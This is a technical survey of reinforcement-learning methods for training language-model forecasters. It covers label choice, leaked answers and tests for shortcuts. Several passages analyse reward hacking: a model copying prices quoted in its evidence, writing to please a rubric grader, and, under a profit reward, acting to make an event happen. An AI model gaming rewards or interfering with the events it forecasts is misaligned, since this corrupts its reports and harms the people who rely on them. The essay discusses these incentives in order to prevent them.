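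In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) used a win-or-lose comparison to select training data, but with the crowd's current forecast in place of the closing price. They generated 16 forecasts per question and kept only those with a better Brier score than the crowd's. Because this could make the model overconfident, they also discarded forecasts more than 0.15 from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's. Of 73,632 pieces of reasoning, 13,253 passed, and the team fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate the 6,000 most recent.

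Those precautions reduce the pull towards extremes but don't remove it. Suppose the crowd's forecast of 0.85 is correct, and the model forecasts 0.80 and 0.90 equally often. The filter keeps the forecasts of 0.90 when the event happens, which is 85% of the time, and the forecasts of 0.80 when it doesn't. The forecasts that pass average 0.885. Averaging them with the crowd's forecast brings the training target down to about 0.868, still above the correct 0.85.

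## Training on a market price or historical frequency instead of the outcome

A designer can reduce outcome noise by scoring the forecast against an estimate of the probability, such as the market price or how often similar events have happened in the past. The model can then learn from far fewer questions, but it also learns any error in the estimate.

Call the number that the forecast is compared with the label, t. Under the Brier reward −(p − t)², the expected reward, given what the model knows, is

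−(p − average label)² − variance of the label.

The forecast affects only the first term, so the best forecast is the average label. That average is q if the label is the outcome, or the price the model should expect from the evidence in its prompt if the label is the market price. The log score has the same optimum when the label replaces y in its formula.

The label's variance determines how quickly the model can find the best report, but doesn't change which report is best. Suppose one attempt gives the correct probability and another is wrong by d. If the label equals the true chance on average and has a standard deviation of s, the two-standard-error test needs about 16s²/d² questions to separate the attempts. With outcomes as labels, s is 0.5, so telling 50% from 40% takes 400 questions, as calculated earlier. With a price that is right on average and has a standard deviation of five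 points, the test needs about four questions.

A price label is also available immediately, so a designer can train on questions that are still open. But if the prompt contains the price, or the model can look it up, the model can get the highest possible reward by copying it.

### Mixing the price with the outcome

A designer can put a weight w on the outcome and 1 − w on the price, so that the label is wy + (1 − w)m. The best report is then

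wq + (1 − w) × expected price.

Under GRPO, scoring a forecast against a weighted average of the outcome y and the market price m trains the same model as scoring it against each separately and adding the two Brier rewards with the same weights. If w is the weight on the outcome, the two rewards differ by w(1 − w)(y − m)². This is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

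Suppose events priced at 5% happen 3% of the time, and the model can't tell them apart any further.

| Weight on the outcome | What the model learns to report | Standard deviation of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.5% | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 4% | 9 points |
| 1 | 3% | 17 points |

Outcomes correct this error slowly, since it takes about 1,160 such questions to separate 3% from 5% by the same test.

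The best weight therefore depends on the amount of data. If a designer simply averaged the labels of n similar questions, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error would be

w = b² / (b² + q(1 − q)/n),

where b is the price's bias. In this example, that is about one half with 73 questions and 0.93 with 1,000.

The designer could instead correct the price first, replacing 5% with 3%, if past results on the same exchange and topic support the correction. Some prices are too unreliable to use as labels without correction. Moshrefi found that National Hockey League contracts trading at 40 cents shortly before they expired almost never paid out.

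### An arithmetic test with coin-flip answers

To test the effect of noisy labels on a task with known answers, Levy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy compared three training methods. The first rewarded the model for getting close to the correct answer. The second replaced each correct answer with the result of a weighted coin flip, so 30 became 100 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. The third rewarded only the correct format.

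The model trained on true answers solved about 75% of the problems, and the one rewarded only for format solved about 67.5%. Models trained on 512 coin flips averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. That average is only one standard deviation below the format-only result, which is weak evidence for Levy's conclusion that the noise usually did active harm. The gap between coin flips and true answers is much clearer, at four standard deviations.

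Even that gap is only partly due to noise. Levy's GRPO runs divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, which distorts training on outcomes. By the approximate formula given earlier, a model that correctly answers 30 is pushed towards about 16 when a coin flip provides the label. The division hurt only the coin-flip runs, because when the true answer is the label, the nearest attempt always earns the highest reward, with or without the division.

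### Training on the prices of 512 Polymarket questions

Levy then trained models of three sizes on the 512 yes/no questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket. Each prompt included a short summary of relevant information, which another language model had gathered online. The label was the market price when the summary was written, and the reward was the log version,

m · ln p + (1 − m) · ln(1 − p),

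with a floor of −5. The floor is less harmful here than it is with outcomes. A forecast of 0% scores −5 whenever the price is above zero, so the model can't gain by calling an unlikely event impossible.

Training went through the questions once, and Levy tested on the last 128. The table shows average scores, where higher is better. The last row is calculated, since a constant 50% forecast scores ln 0.5 whatever the prices are.

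| Forecaster | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |
| Always 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 |

On average, all three trained models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger general model from 2024. But Claude was only slightly better than always answering 50%, and the untrained Qwen models were much worse. The smallest model could have made more than three-quarters of its improvement by learning to answer 50% every time. A lower constant forecast can do even better if most prices are low. For example, if the average price were 10%, always answering 10% would score −0.325. Xu and colleagues warn that training can get credit for fixing a distortion that a simple calibration step would also fix, and these results don't rule that out.

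The scores measure agreement with prices, not with outcomes. If the prices are calibrated whatever the model forecasts, the two are closely related, because

average Brier loss = average squared distance from the price + the market's own Brier loss.

A forecaster closer to the price is then also closer to the truth on average. Where prices are biased, rewarding agreement with them rewards the bias. In the longshot example, a forecaster who reports the market price of 5% scores better than one who correctly reports 3%. Levy's experiment shows that a small model can learn to estimate market prices from a short summary, but not that the model predicts events better than Claude.

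The advantage also depended on the short summaries. With longer ones, Claude improved much more than the trained models. Model size made no clear difference after training, and Levy suggests that the summaries limited all three models. Some summaries were also wrong. One included the false claim that the market on whether an Israel–Iran ceasefire would break by 11 July had already resolved "yes", and a trained model answered 100%, although the market price was 0.6%.

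In a note dated October 2026, Levy reports that four of the 512 short summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. Levy calculates that these four could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, averaged over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 test questions, the limit would be about 0.16, still smaller than the gap between Claude and any of the trained models.

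### Outcome runs that settled on 50%

Levy had first tried outcomes as labels, using resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and could read versions of Wikipedia articles from before the forecast date. They consistently ended up answering 50% to every question, for a Brier score of 0.25. If about 30% of the questions resolved "yes", as is typical on Metaculus, the models failed to learn even that overall frequency, since always answering 30% would have scored 0.21.

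The thesis attributes this failure to outcome noise. In the October 2026 note, Levy adds that these runs also divided by the standard deviation, regrets not having removed the division, and says that this weakens the thesis's results on outcome training. The division makes the runs a poor test of outcome labels, but it doesn't readily explain this failure, because it usually pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1 and distorts them little near 50%.

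More likely, the models started out overconfident and knowing little. Such a model improves its Brier score by moving its forecasts towards 50%. Once all its attempts at a question give 50%, they all get the same reward, so GRPO has no training signal from that question.

Levy has since switched to outcome labels. A follow-up post, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* (2026), describes training DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger open model, with search and data tools restricted to information from before the forecast date. Levy reports that after a few thousand dollars of training, the model clearly beat larger closed models on 100 questions from a spring 2026 Metaculus contest. The model, the tools and the labels all changed, so we can't tell from this result how much the change in labels mattered.

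The post still says that price training is the more stable method and quickly improves forecasts on heavily traded questions. But the improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of questions. Levy hypothesizes that popular questions attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of reasoning for itself. If so, price training rewards a shortcut that doesn't work on questions few people have discussed.

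Levy also suggests getting more information from each outcome by asking when an event will happen, rather than whether it will happen by a deadline, and scoring the model's whole distribution over dates. If the event happens one day after the deadline, the yes/no question resolves to "no", but a forecast that put most of its probability near that date would score well. In the Thinking Machines guest post, Mantic's model already gives a distribution over dates, but the reward scores only the yes/no answer derived from it.

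### Historical win rates in American football

A historical frequency can serve as the label when many similar situations have occurred. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, at each play of an NFL game, the chance that the team with the ball would win. Scoring each forecast against the game's result made calibration worse.

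The first of their two reasons is outcome noise, which pulls the model towards whichever result occurred. This noise may be especially severe here because all the plays in a game share one final result. An NFL season has fewer than 300 games, so its tens of thousands of plays provide fewer than 300 independent outcomes.

Second, training on outcomes can damage the model's written reasoning. If a team with a 20% chance wins, training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the highest forecasts, even if that reasoning was bad. Singh and colleagues found that the model's arguments became incoherent.

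To reduce the noise, they replaced the result with the historical win rate of teams in a similar game situation. For example, if such teams had won in 80 of 100 past cases, the label would be 0.80, with a standard error of about four percentage points. A single result would have a standard deviation of 40 points. If the 100 cases were plays from only 20 games, the standard error of the label would be closer to nine points.

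To protect the reasoning, they either had the model forecast without writing any or masked the gradient, so that training adjusted the model only through the tokens of the final forecast. The masked model's forecasts still followed from its reasoning, unlike those of a model trained the ordinary way.

When it answered directly, the trained model was as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading general model without special training. But all the forecasters except the market, including a simple table of historical results, had the same Brier score. The general model must therefore have had more resolution, which made up for its worse calibration. The market's score was slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information that the other forecasters didn't have.

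The tie with the table suggests that the model learned to reproduce historical rates and little else, which is all this reward trains it to do. Suppose teams in a given situation have won 80% of the time, but one such team has just lost its quarterback to injury and its true chance is 65%. If the definition of a similar situation leaves out injuries, the label is still 0.80, and a model that lowers its forecast to 0.65 loses reward. A narrower definition would include the injury but leave fewer past cases, so the label would be noisier. The method is also of little use for one-off questions, such as who will become a country's prime minister.

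Masking also has drawbacks. It prevents training from directly rewarding better reasoning, such as checking a team's recent form. The protection may also be incomplete, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trained models to argue about moral questions, found that final answers repeated less of the preceding reasoning with masking. It warns that masking could separate a model's stated justification from its verdict.

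### Why other runs learned from outcomes

Several teams have trained good forecasters on outcomes alone, so it can be done despite the noise. Data volume may explain the difference. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* argues that noise is hard to overcome partly because similar events are rare, which leaves little to average over. The successful runs by Mantic and by Turtel and colleagues used thousands of questions, and those in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used at least 10,000. Levy's arithmetic test used 512, barely enough to detect a ten-point error. But *AlphaBet* succeeded with only 1,028 events, so a very large set isn't always necessary.

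Model size probably helps. Most of the successful models had between 14 and 120 billion parameters, and a capable model only needs to adjust forecasts that are already reasonable. Levy notes that small models produce wilder guesses. In a large group of attempts, one will be near 0% and another near 100%, so an extreme guess scores best whatever the outcome. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Bereket and Leskovec got well-calibrated forecasts from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on single laboratory results.

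The algorithm is the best-supported explanation, since removing the division was enough to make outcome training work in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments and in *AlphaBet*. No comparable experiment varies only the number of questions or only the model size. Nobody appears to have compared price and outcome labels on the same real questions with the division removed, so we don't know how large the price label's advantage is in practice.

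### When a price label holds the model back

A model trained only on market prices can still beat the market when the market's errors are random, because it learns the average price for the evidence it is given. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, but thin trading leaves the price at 20% or 40%, equally often and for no reason visible in the evidence. The model learns to report 30%, and its expected Brier loss is 0.01 lower than the market's.

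Training on market prices stops the model from correcting the market's systematic errors. If the model can recognize longshots, it learns to overprice them as the market does. Training on prices also discourages the model from using information that traders have missed. If the evidence supports 60% but similar evidence usually goes with a price of 50%, the model scores best by reporting 50%. A later price can be a better label if traders have caught up by then, but the model still learns any biases that remain in it.

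This limit hardly matters when a model's forecasts are much worse than the market's. If the model's errors are typically ten points and the market's are two, training on the price corrects most of the error with little noise. Outcomes become necessary once the model's errors are about as small as the market's, but by then the model learns from them slowly. By the two-standard-error test, correcting a two-point error near 50% takes about 10,000 questions, which is as many as the larger sets of real questions contain. A designer who has both kinds of label could therefore start with a low weight on the outcome and raise it as the model's accuracy approaches the market's.

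Price labels also limit training to questions that people are trading. Chandak and colleagues' project post, *OpenForecaster*, notes that 81% of the questions in Prophet Arena, a benchmark that draws on Kalshi markets, are about sports. It says a model trained on such a set is likely to learn rules of thumb about sports instead of general forecasting. Outcome labels can come from any dated news article, including articles on subjects with no market.

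## Preparing questions and evidence so that the answer cannot leak

A strictly proper score rewards the most accurate probability given all the information available to the model. If the evidence includes an article that reports the result, the best forecast is close to 0 or 1, and copying the answer earns as much reward as predicting it. The reward won't discourage such shortcuts, so the designer has to remove them from the data.

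Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions that a language model had written from news articles. Qwen3-8B's forecasts got worse, perhaps because it learned shortcuts. When they removed leaked answers before training, the same number of questions improved the forecasts.

### How a few leaked answers teach overconfidence

Suppose 200 of 5,000 training prompts contain an article that treats the event as settled. In 100 of them, the article is an early report, and such reports are right 70% of the time. In the other 100, the publisher updated the page after the event, so the article is always right. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, the event happens in 170 of the 200 cases and the best forecast in training is 85%. Once in use, the model sees only early reports, so a forecast of 85% is too high.

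| Forecast | Expected log score in training | Expected log score in use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 70% | −0.484 | −0.611 |
| 85% | −0.423 | −0.683 |

Leaks in 2% of the training set have removed almost nine-tenths of the model's advantage over always forecasting 50% on questions of this kind.

The damage is greater if some wording appears only in leaked articles. The reward then pushes the forecast to the highest allowed probability, which is 99.9% in the set-up of Turtel and colleagues. The log score gives a stronger incentive to do this than the Brier score, since moving from 95% to 99.9% on an event that is certain to happen gains 0.050 under the log score and 0.0025 under the Brier score. If similar wording correctly indicates the outcome only 90% of the time once the model is in use, a forecast of 99.9% has an expected log score of −0.692, about the same as a forecast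 of 50%. A forecast of 90% would have an expected log score of −0.325.

### Dating what the model knows and reads

Outcomes can leak through the evidence or through the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Xu and colleagues point out that cleaning the data doesn't remove outcomes stored in the weights. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central-bank statements, gives an example. A model trained on text from 2022 doesn't have to infer from a 2021 Federal Reserve statement that inflation will rise, because its training text already covered the rise.

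Stated knowledge cutoffs are a poor guide to what a model has learned. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October.

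A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated training cutoff, because its weights can't contain anything later. Qwen3's developer released it in April 2025 without stating a cutoff, so it may have already known some of the answers when two studies trained it on earlier questions. Turtel and colleagues used forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025, and Chandak and colleagues used questions that resolved from January 2024 to April 2025. The risk is probably modest, since Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3 usually treats 2024 as the future. They also tested only on events from May 2025 onwards, after its release.

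A designer can test whether a model remembers outcomes by giving it only a date and asking what happened. *Reading or Remembering?* uses such probes, but warns that a single year of economic data has too few mixed outcomes to show whether a model remembers particular quarters.

The model also learns facts during training. If one question teaches it who won an election, it can work out that the same candidate won their party's primary. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues object that the model then practises only short-range forecasting. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order.

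Old articles can contain new information, because publishers update pages without changing the date and sidebars show current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January–September 2024. One page dated 14 January highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

Search rankings can leak information even when every page is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently ranked results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model could learn that highly ranked topics are likely to matter later.

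### Writing questions without hindsight

A question can reveal its own answer. Chandak and colleagues used a model to write questions from news reports. They told it not to give the answer away, but over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer word for word. A second model fixed or rejected about 90% of these, and an exact text search removed the rest. These steps and other filters reduced 744,963 candidate questions to 52,183.

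Hindsight that affects which questions get written is harder to remove. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from Daily Oracle, a question set generated from news, about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this in advance, so the odd details suggest that it happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set is too specific in this way, though they call that judgement subjective.

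To measure how much a question's wording reveals its answer, they also trained DeBERTa, a small model from 2021, on the questions without any news. It answered up to 80% of Daily Oracle's four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% by chance. It got 55% on a version they regenerated with newer models and better prompts. On yes/no questions, where chance was 50%, it got only 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold. This check takes little compute, so a designer can run it before training.

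Selecting only resolved questions can also reveal answers. A set built in 2024 can include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" only if the answer is already "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. A model trained on such a set learns that questions with distant deadlines usually resolve "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* had resolved early in this way. The designer can prevent this by keeping only questions whose answer, whether "yes" or "no", would have been known by the time the set was built.

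Another approach is to write questions from material published before the forecast date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses calendars of scheduled announcements. One question, dated 1 July 2026, asks whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. A fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier figures, so the outcome can't influence it. The method isn't yet fully automatic, and the team wrote some questions in the first release with the outcomes visible.

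### Recording the right answer

A proper score rewards the probability that the *recorded* answer will be "yes". If the resolver gets a fraction η of answers wrong at random, the best report is

η + (1 − 2η)q.

If 2% of resolved answers are wrong, the model should report 2.1% for an event with a 0.1% chance and 3.9% for one with a 2% chance. The errors therefore make small probabilities harder to tell apart, and distinguishing them is the main reason to choose the log score. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for an automatic resolver that used web search.

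Ambiguous criteria cause systematic errors. If "reach a deal" could mean announcing one or signing one, and the resolver always accepts an announcement, the model learns to predict announcements. Chandak and colleagues' filter rejected 60% of candidate questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. When they gave Qwen3-32B the source articles for the final set, it answered 95% of the questions correctly, so a few per cent of the recorded answers may still be wrong or unclear.

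Discarding doubtful cases, as Turtel and colleagues do, can introduce a different bias. Suppose 30% of events happen, and the resolver can confirm the outcome of 95% of those but only 60% of the rest. About 40% of the remaining questions then have the answer "yes", and the model learns to forecast too high.

### Repeated events and visible prices

Most questions resolve "no", so a model may learn to always answer "no", and some question templates make the imbalance worse. *FutureWorld* generates about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites, including questions such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. Only one such range can be right, so a model could do well on these questions by recognizing the template. To limit repetition, *FutureWorld*'s developers group similar questions within each topic and keep one from each group, for a total of 500 a day.

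When many questions depend on one event, a bold guess about that event can look like skill. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin that determines the odds for a long series of later flips. If it lands heads, each later flip has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, each has a one-third chance. Someone who can't see the hidden coin should forecast a 50% chance of heads for every flip, for a log score of −0.69 per flip. Always forecasting 67% scores −0.64 if the hidden coin landed heads and −0.87 if it landed tails, an average of −0.75. Always forecasting 33% has the same average, with the two scores swapped. Forecasting 50% is therefore best on average, but whichever bold forecast matches the hidden coin scores better. If hundreds of training questions depend on one election, that election is like a single toss of the hidden coin, and training would reinforce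 whichever bold forecast happened to match the result.

The model can also take a shortcut by copying market prices that appear in the evidence. *FutureWorld* doesn't block betting or prediction-market sites, and acknowledges that these can give agents a substantial advantage. Wang and colleagues reject pages from known prediction-market sites, but an ordinary news story can still quote the odds. For testing, Paleka and colleagues propose showing the model the price and measuring how much its forecast improves on that price. Showing the price in training makes sense if users will also supply one, because otherwise the model learns to rely on information it won't have.

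### Searching a frozen archive

One way to control the evidence is to let the model search only a fixed collection of dated articles. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 18.8 million news articles with resolved Polymarket events. As in *AlphaBet*, the agent can search only news dated up to the day of each forecast, and the last forecast comes at least two days before the market closes. Each event goes entirely into either the training or the test set. The number of forecast dates per event is proportional to the square root of the event's length, so a few long events can't dominate.

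The archive prevents leaks only if its dates are reliable. Ye and colleagues use the publication date for 58.6% of articles, the modification date for 28.3%, and the date when a web crawler saved the page for the rest. The publisher may have edited a page after publication but before the crawler saved it, so a language model also checks the most relevant articles for leaked outcomes. Wang and colleagues instead date each page in their news archive by when the crawler saved it. This prevents the problem, but an article stays hidden until the crawler reaches it.

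Filtering reduced Ye and colleagues' 13,671 candidate training events to 1,338, mostly by removing short or thinly traded markets. One filter uses the outcome, dropping events for which the market gave the actual outcome more than about a 95% chance on average. If 100 events trade steadily at 97% and the prices are right, this filter removes the 97 that happen and keeps the three that don't, so a model trained on the remainder would learn that strong favourites lose. The effect on the whole set is limited, because this filter and a related one together removed only 188 of the 1,965 events that reached that stage.

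Ye and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's research, which cut the small model's Brier score from 0.924 to 0.749 on a scale from 0 to 2. The evidence for reinforcement learning comes from *AlphaBet*, which also improved forecasts on these test events.

A news archive may lack company and regulator pages, so Wang and colleagues add live web results. A language model, given neither the question nor the answer, checks whether each page's text was public before the forecast date. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. In a sample of 3,087, it passed 14 pages that, according to a more careful review, contained information from after the forecast date. At that rate, about 1,400 leaking pages would have passed in the full set.

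Showing the answer to the filter would make leaks easier to spot but could distort the evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a filter that was given the answer and removed a legitimate award forecast because it matched the result. If pundits are right 70% of the time and such a filter removes half of their correct forecasts but none of their incorrect ones, only about 54% of the remaining forecasts are right, and the model would learn to trust pundits too little.

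### Training on questions that are still open

*FutureWorld* avoids leaked outcomes by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Each evening, the agent researches questions that should resolve the next day, and the system stores its attempts. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model. Three small models improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration over eight days of training.

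The method is slow and wastes data. On average, the system discarded 35.65% of questions because they had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. At that rate, generating 500 questions a day for eight days yields about 2,600 usable ones. The questions also cover events only a day ahead, and a designer can't rerun the same day to compare two rewards, which is possible with an archive.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* also trains on open questions but doesn't wait for outcomes. The agent works in stretches and ends each with a summary of its probabilities, evidence, searches and next steps. The agent then continues from that summary alone. A second language model grades each stretch on its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. The reward is the average grade on a scale from 0 to 1, or −1 for serious faults such as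 inventing facts or using a leaked outcome.

These grades arrive immediately, contain no outcome noise and can reward a good search even when the forecast turns out badly. The researchers prove that such grades can reduce noise without changing the average direction of training, but only if each grade matches how much the graded stretch raised the expected final reward. The rubric doesn't guarantee this, so an honest probability is the best report only if the grader scores it highest.

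The new shortcut is to write whatever the grader scores highly. The results don't show whether this happened, but there is reason for concern. Rubric training with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, improved the Brier score on 126 Polymarket questions from 0.162 to 0.147 when it started from a model that had learned to write summaries. Without the summaries, the same kind of training left the original model further behind the market than before. Reasoning also grew 16–26% longer, which could mean more careful work or more text aimed at raising the grader's score.

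In 150 attempts, leading agents picked the right outcome about as often when they made errors of reasoning or research as when they didn't. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But if the errors have little effect on forecasts, a reward for avoiding them may mostly teach style. A designer could check by storing the graded attempts until the events resolve, then seeing whether those with higher grades have better Brier scores.

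### When forecasts or trades change the event

Turtel and colleagues assume that outcomes don't depend on the model. This is true of past events, but a published forecast can influence a future one. Suppose customers withdraw money when they see a high forecast of a bank's failure, so that a forecast of p makes the chance of failure 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast of 50% is accurate, because it produces a 50% chance, but its expected Brier loss is 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% produce chances of 10% and 90%, and each has an expected loss of 0.10. The Brier score therefore favours either extreme over the accurate forecast, and does not favour saving the bank over ruining it.

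A profit reward gives an agent a more direct reason to interfere. If the agent buys a contract at 0.10 and then makes the event happen, it earns 0.90. Some outcomes would be easy to influence, such as which words Google will use on its next earnings call, a question in *FutureWorld*'s daily benchmark.

Training on past events removes the agent's incentive to influence the outcome. Simulated trades on live events also remove it if the forecasts stay private until the outcome is known. The agent should also be unable to post, send messages or trade while it researches.

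## Testing a trained forecaster for shortcuts

Even with clean training data, a model can learn a shortcut such as repeating the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes". A designer should therefore test the finished model on questions that resolved after the last training question. The easiest tests compare its forecasts with ones made without any information about the event.

### Forecasters that know nothing

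One such forecaster answers every question with the base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without any news. On the half that resolved from the end of June 2025, the base rate had a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models beat it by only 0.024 to 0.033. Qwen2.5-32B's lead of 0.006 could be luck, and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the base rate, at 0.234. A model that starts at Qwen2.5-7B's score could improve by 0.018 in training just by learning to give the base rate every time.

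The baseline for accuracy is always answering "no". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models on 300 Kalshi questions, 60% of which resolved "no". The models were right 64% to 69% of the time. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than always forecasting the base rate, at 0.227 against 0.240.

GPT-5.2 had the worst Brier score, 0.433, but this probably reflects a recording error. It gave a probability below 50% on only one question. If these were probabilities of "yes", it would have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65.3% of the time. The model probably stated its confidence in its own answer, so "96% sure of no" was recorded as a 96% chance of "yes". When a model scores far worse than the base rate, the designer should check the scoring code first.

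Base rates also vary by topic. In Nel's sample, 60% of questions about companies resolved "yes", but only 21% of those about elections did. Giving every question the rate for its category would have scored about 0.224, better than any of the models. This overstates how good the baseline is, because the rates come from the same 300 questions, and more than half of the gain over using one rate for every question would appear by chance. A designer should instead take category rates from the training set, where the model could have learned them.

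On questions with several possible answers, the know-nothing forecaster gives each answer the same probability. In the test of *AlphaBet*, the untrained model scored 0.731, better than the know-nothing forecaster's 0.771. But the two were nearly tied on the log score, where the untrained model trailed the market by 0.726 and the know-nothing forecaster trailed it by 0.727. Training reduced the model's gap to 0.399.

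If the prompt includes a market price, the model should at least beat a forecaster that copies the price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, describes a language model that failed this test on ForecastBench's market questions. The model saw the price but couldn't search, and it scored 0.103, while copying the price scored 0.096 (lower is better).

The last of these forecasters nudges each price towards 0 or 1. This is easiest in log-odds, where a probability x becomes L(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). Multiplying the log-odds by 1.14 turns a 5-cent Kalshi price into about 3.4%, the rate at which contracts at that price actually pay out. The nudged forecast beats the price on about 97% of questions at that price, but barely improves the average Brier score. A model whose results show the same pattern has probably learned to nudge. To check, the designer can fit the multiplier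 on earlier questions and see whether the model also beats the nudged price.

### Separating calibration from resolution

A model can beat its untrained version by learning the base rate alone. The meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score helps to detect this. Sort N forecasts into groups of similar probability. Group k has nₖ questions, an average forecast of pₖ and a share oₖ that resolved "yes", while the share across all questions is o. Then

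Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is the calibration error, the second is resolution, and the third is the score from always forecasting the base rate. The formula is exact if all forecasts within a group are equal. The table applies it to four forecasters on a test set where 30% of events happen. Each row except the second splits the questions in half.

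| Forecaster | Forecasts | Share that happened | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50% and 70% | 20% and 40% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Model that learned the base rate | 20% and 40% | 20% and 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Model that learned about events | 10% and 50% | 10% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The third forecaster just subtracts 30 points from each of the untrained model's forecasts. This improves the Brier score by 0.09, but the forecaster separates likely from unlikely events no better than the untrained model does.

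For Claude Opus on the later Polymarket questions, Li and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and a base-rate score of 0.215, which gives a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect calibration would improve the score by only 0.012. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, training on the log score more than halved the calibration error but barely improved the ranking score. That result is closer to the table's third row than to its fourth.

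Testing a model without its evidence is another way to find out what it has learned. *AlphaBet* asked the trained and untrained models for forecasts without any articles. The trained model's Brier score was still better by 0.035, more than half of its lead of about 0.06 when both models read the same articles. The untrained model scored 0.801 without articles, worse than giving every answer the same probability, and the trained model scored 0.765. Much of the improvement probably came from making fewer confident guesses.

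The designer can also correct the untrained model's forecasts with a simple formula, a + b·L(p), fitted on earlier questions. If the trained model doesn't beat this corrected version, there is no sign that training taught it anything beyond calibration.

Small test sets make resolution look better than it is, because the share of "yes" outcomes varies between groups by chance. With 300 questions in ten equal groups and a base rate of 30%, a forecaster with no skill would show a resolution of about 0.006.

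### Does the forecast add anything to the price?

A model can be less accurate than the market and still know something that the market doesn't. To test this, the designer can fit a logistic regression, which chooses a, b and c to predict the outcomes as well as possible:

log-odds of the event = a + b · L(m) + c · L(p).

| a | b | c | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The price is right and the forecast adds nothing |
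| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | The best estimate lies 30% of the way from the price to the forecast |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | The forecast already contains everything in the price |
| 0 | 1.14 | 0 | Prices are too close to 50%, and the forecast adds nothing |
| Below 0 | 1 | 0 | "Yes" is overpriced, and the forecast adds nothing |

With the coefficients in the second row, a price of 50% and a forecast of 70% combine to give 56%.

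The constant a and the coefficient b absorb the market's general biases, so a model gets no credit for exploiting them. If the forecast is just an adjusted price, L(p) is a multiple of L(m) and the regression can't separate b from c. The designer should therefore also fit the regression without the forecast. If adding the forecast doesn't improve predictions on new questions, the forecast contains no information beyond the price.

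The regression can detect information in a forecast that a comparison of Brier scores misses. Suppose the price is 50%, the true chance is 52.5% and the model's forecast is 55%. The model and the market have the same expected Brier score, but the regression gives the forecast a weight of about one half.

*AIA Forecaster* ran a similar regression on probabilities instead of log-odds. On a set of heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. The best mixture gave the system a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47, and scored 0.106. The system therefore added information even though the market was more accurate. On ForecastBench's market questions, where the system was more accurate than the price, its weight was 0.87.

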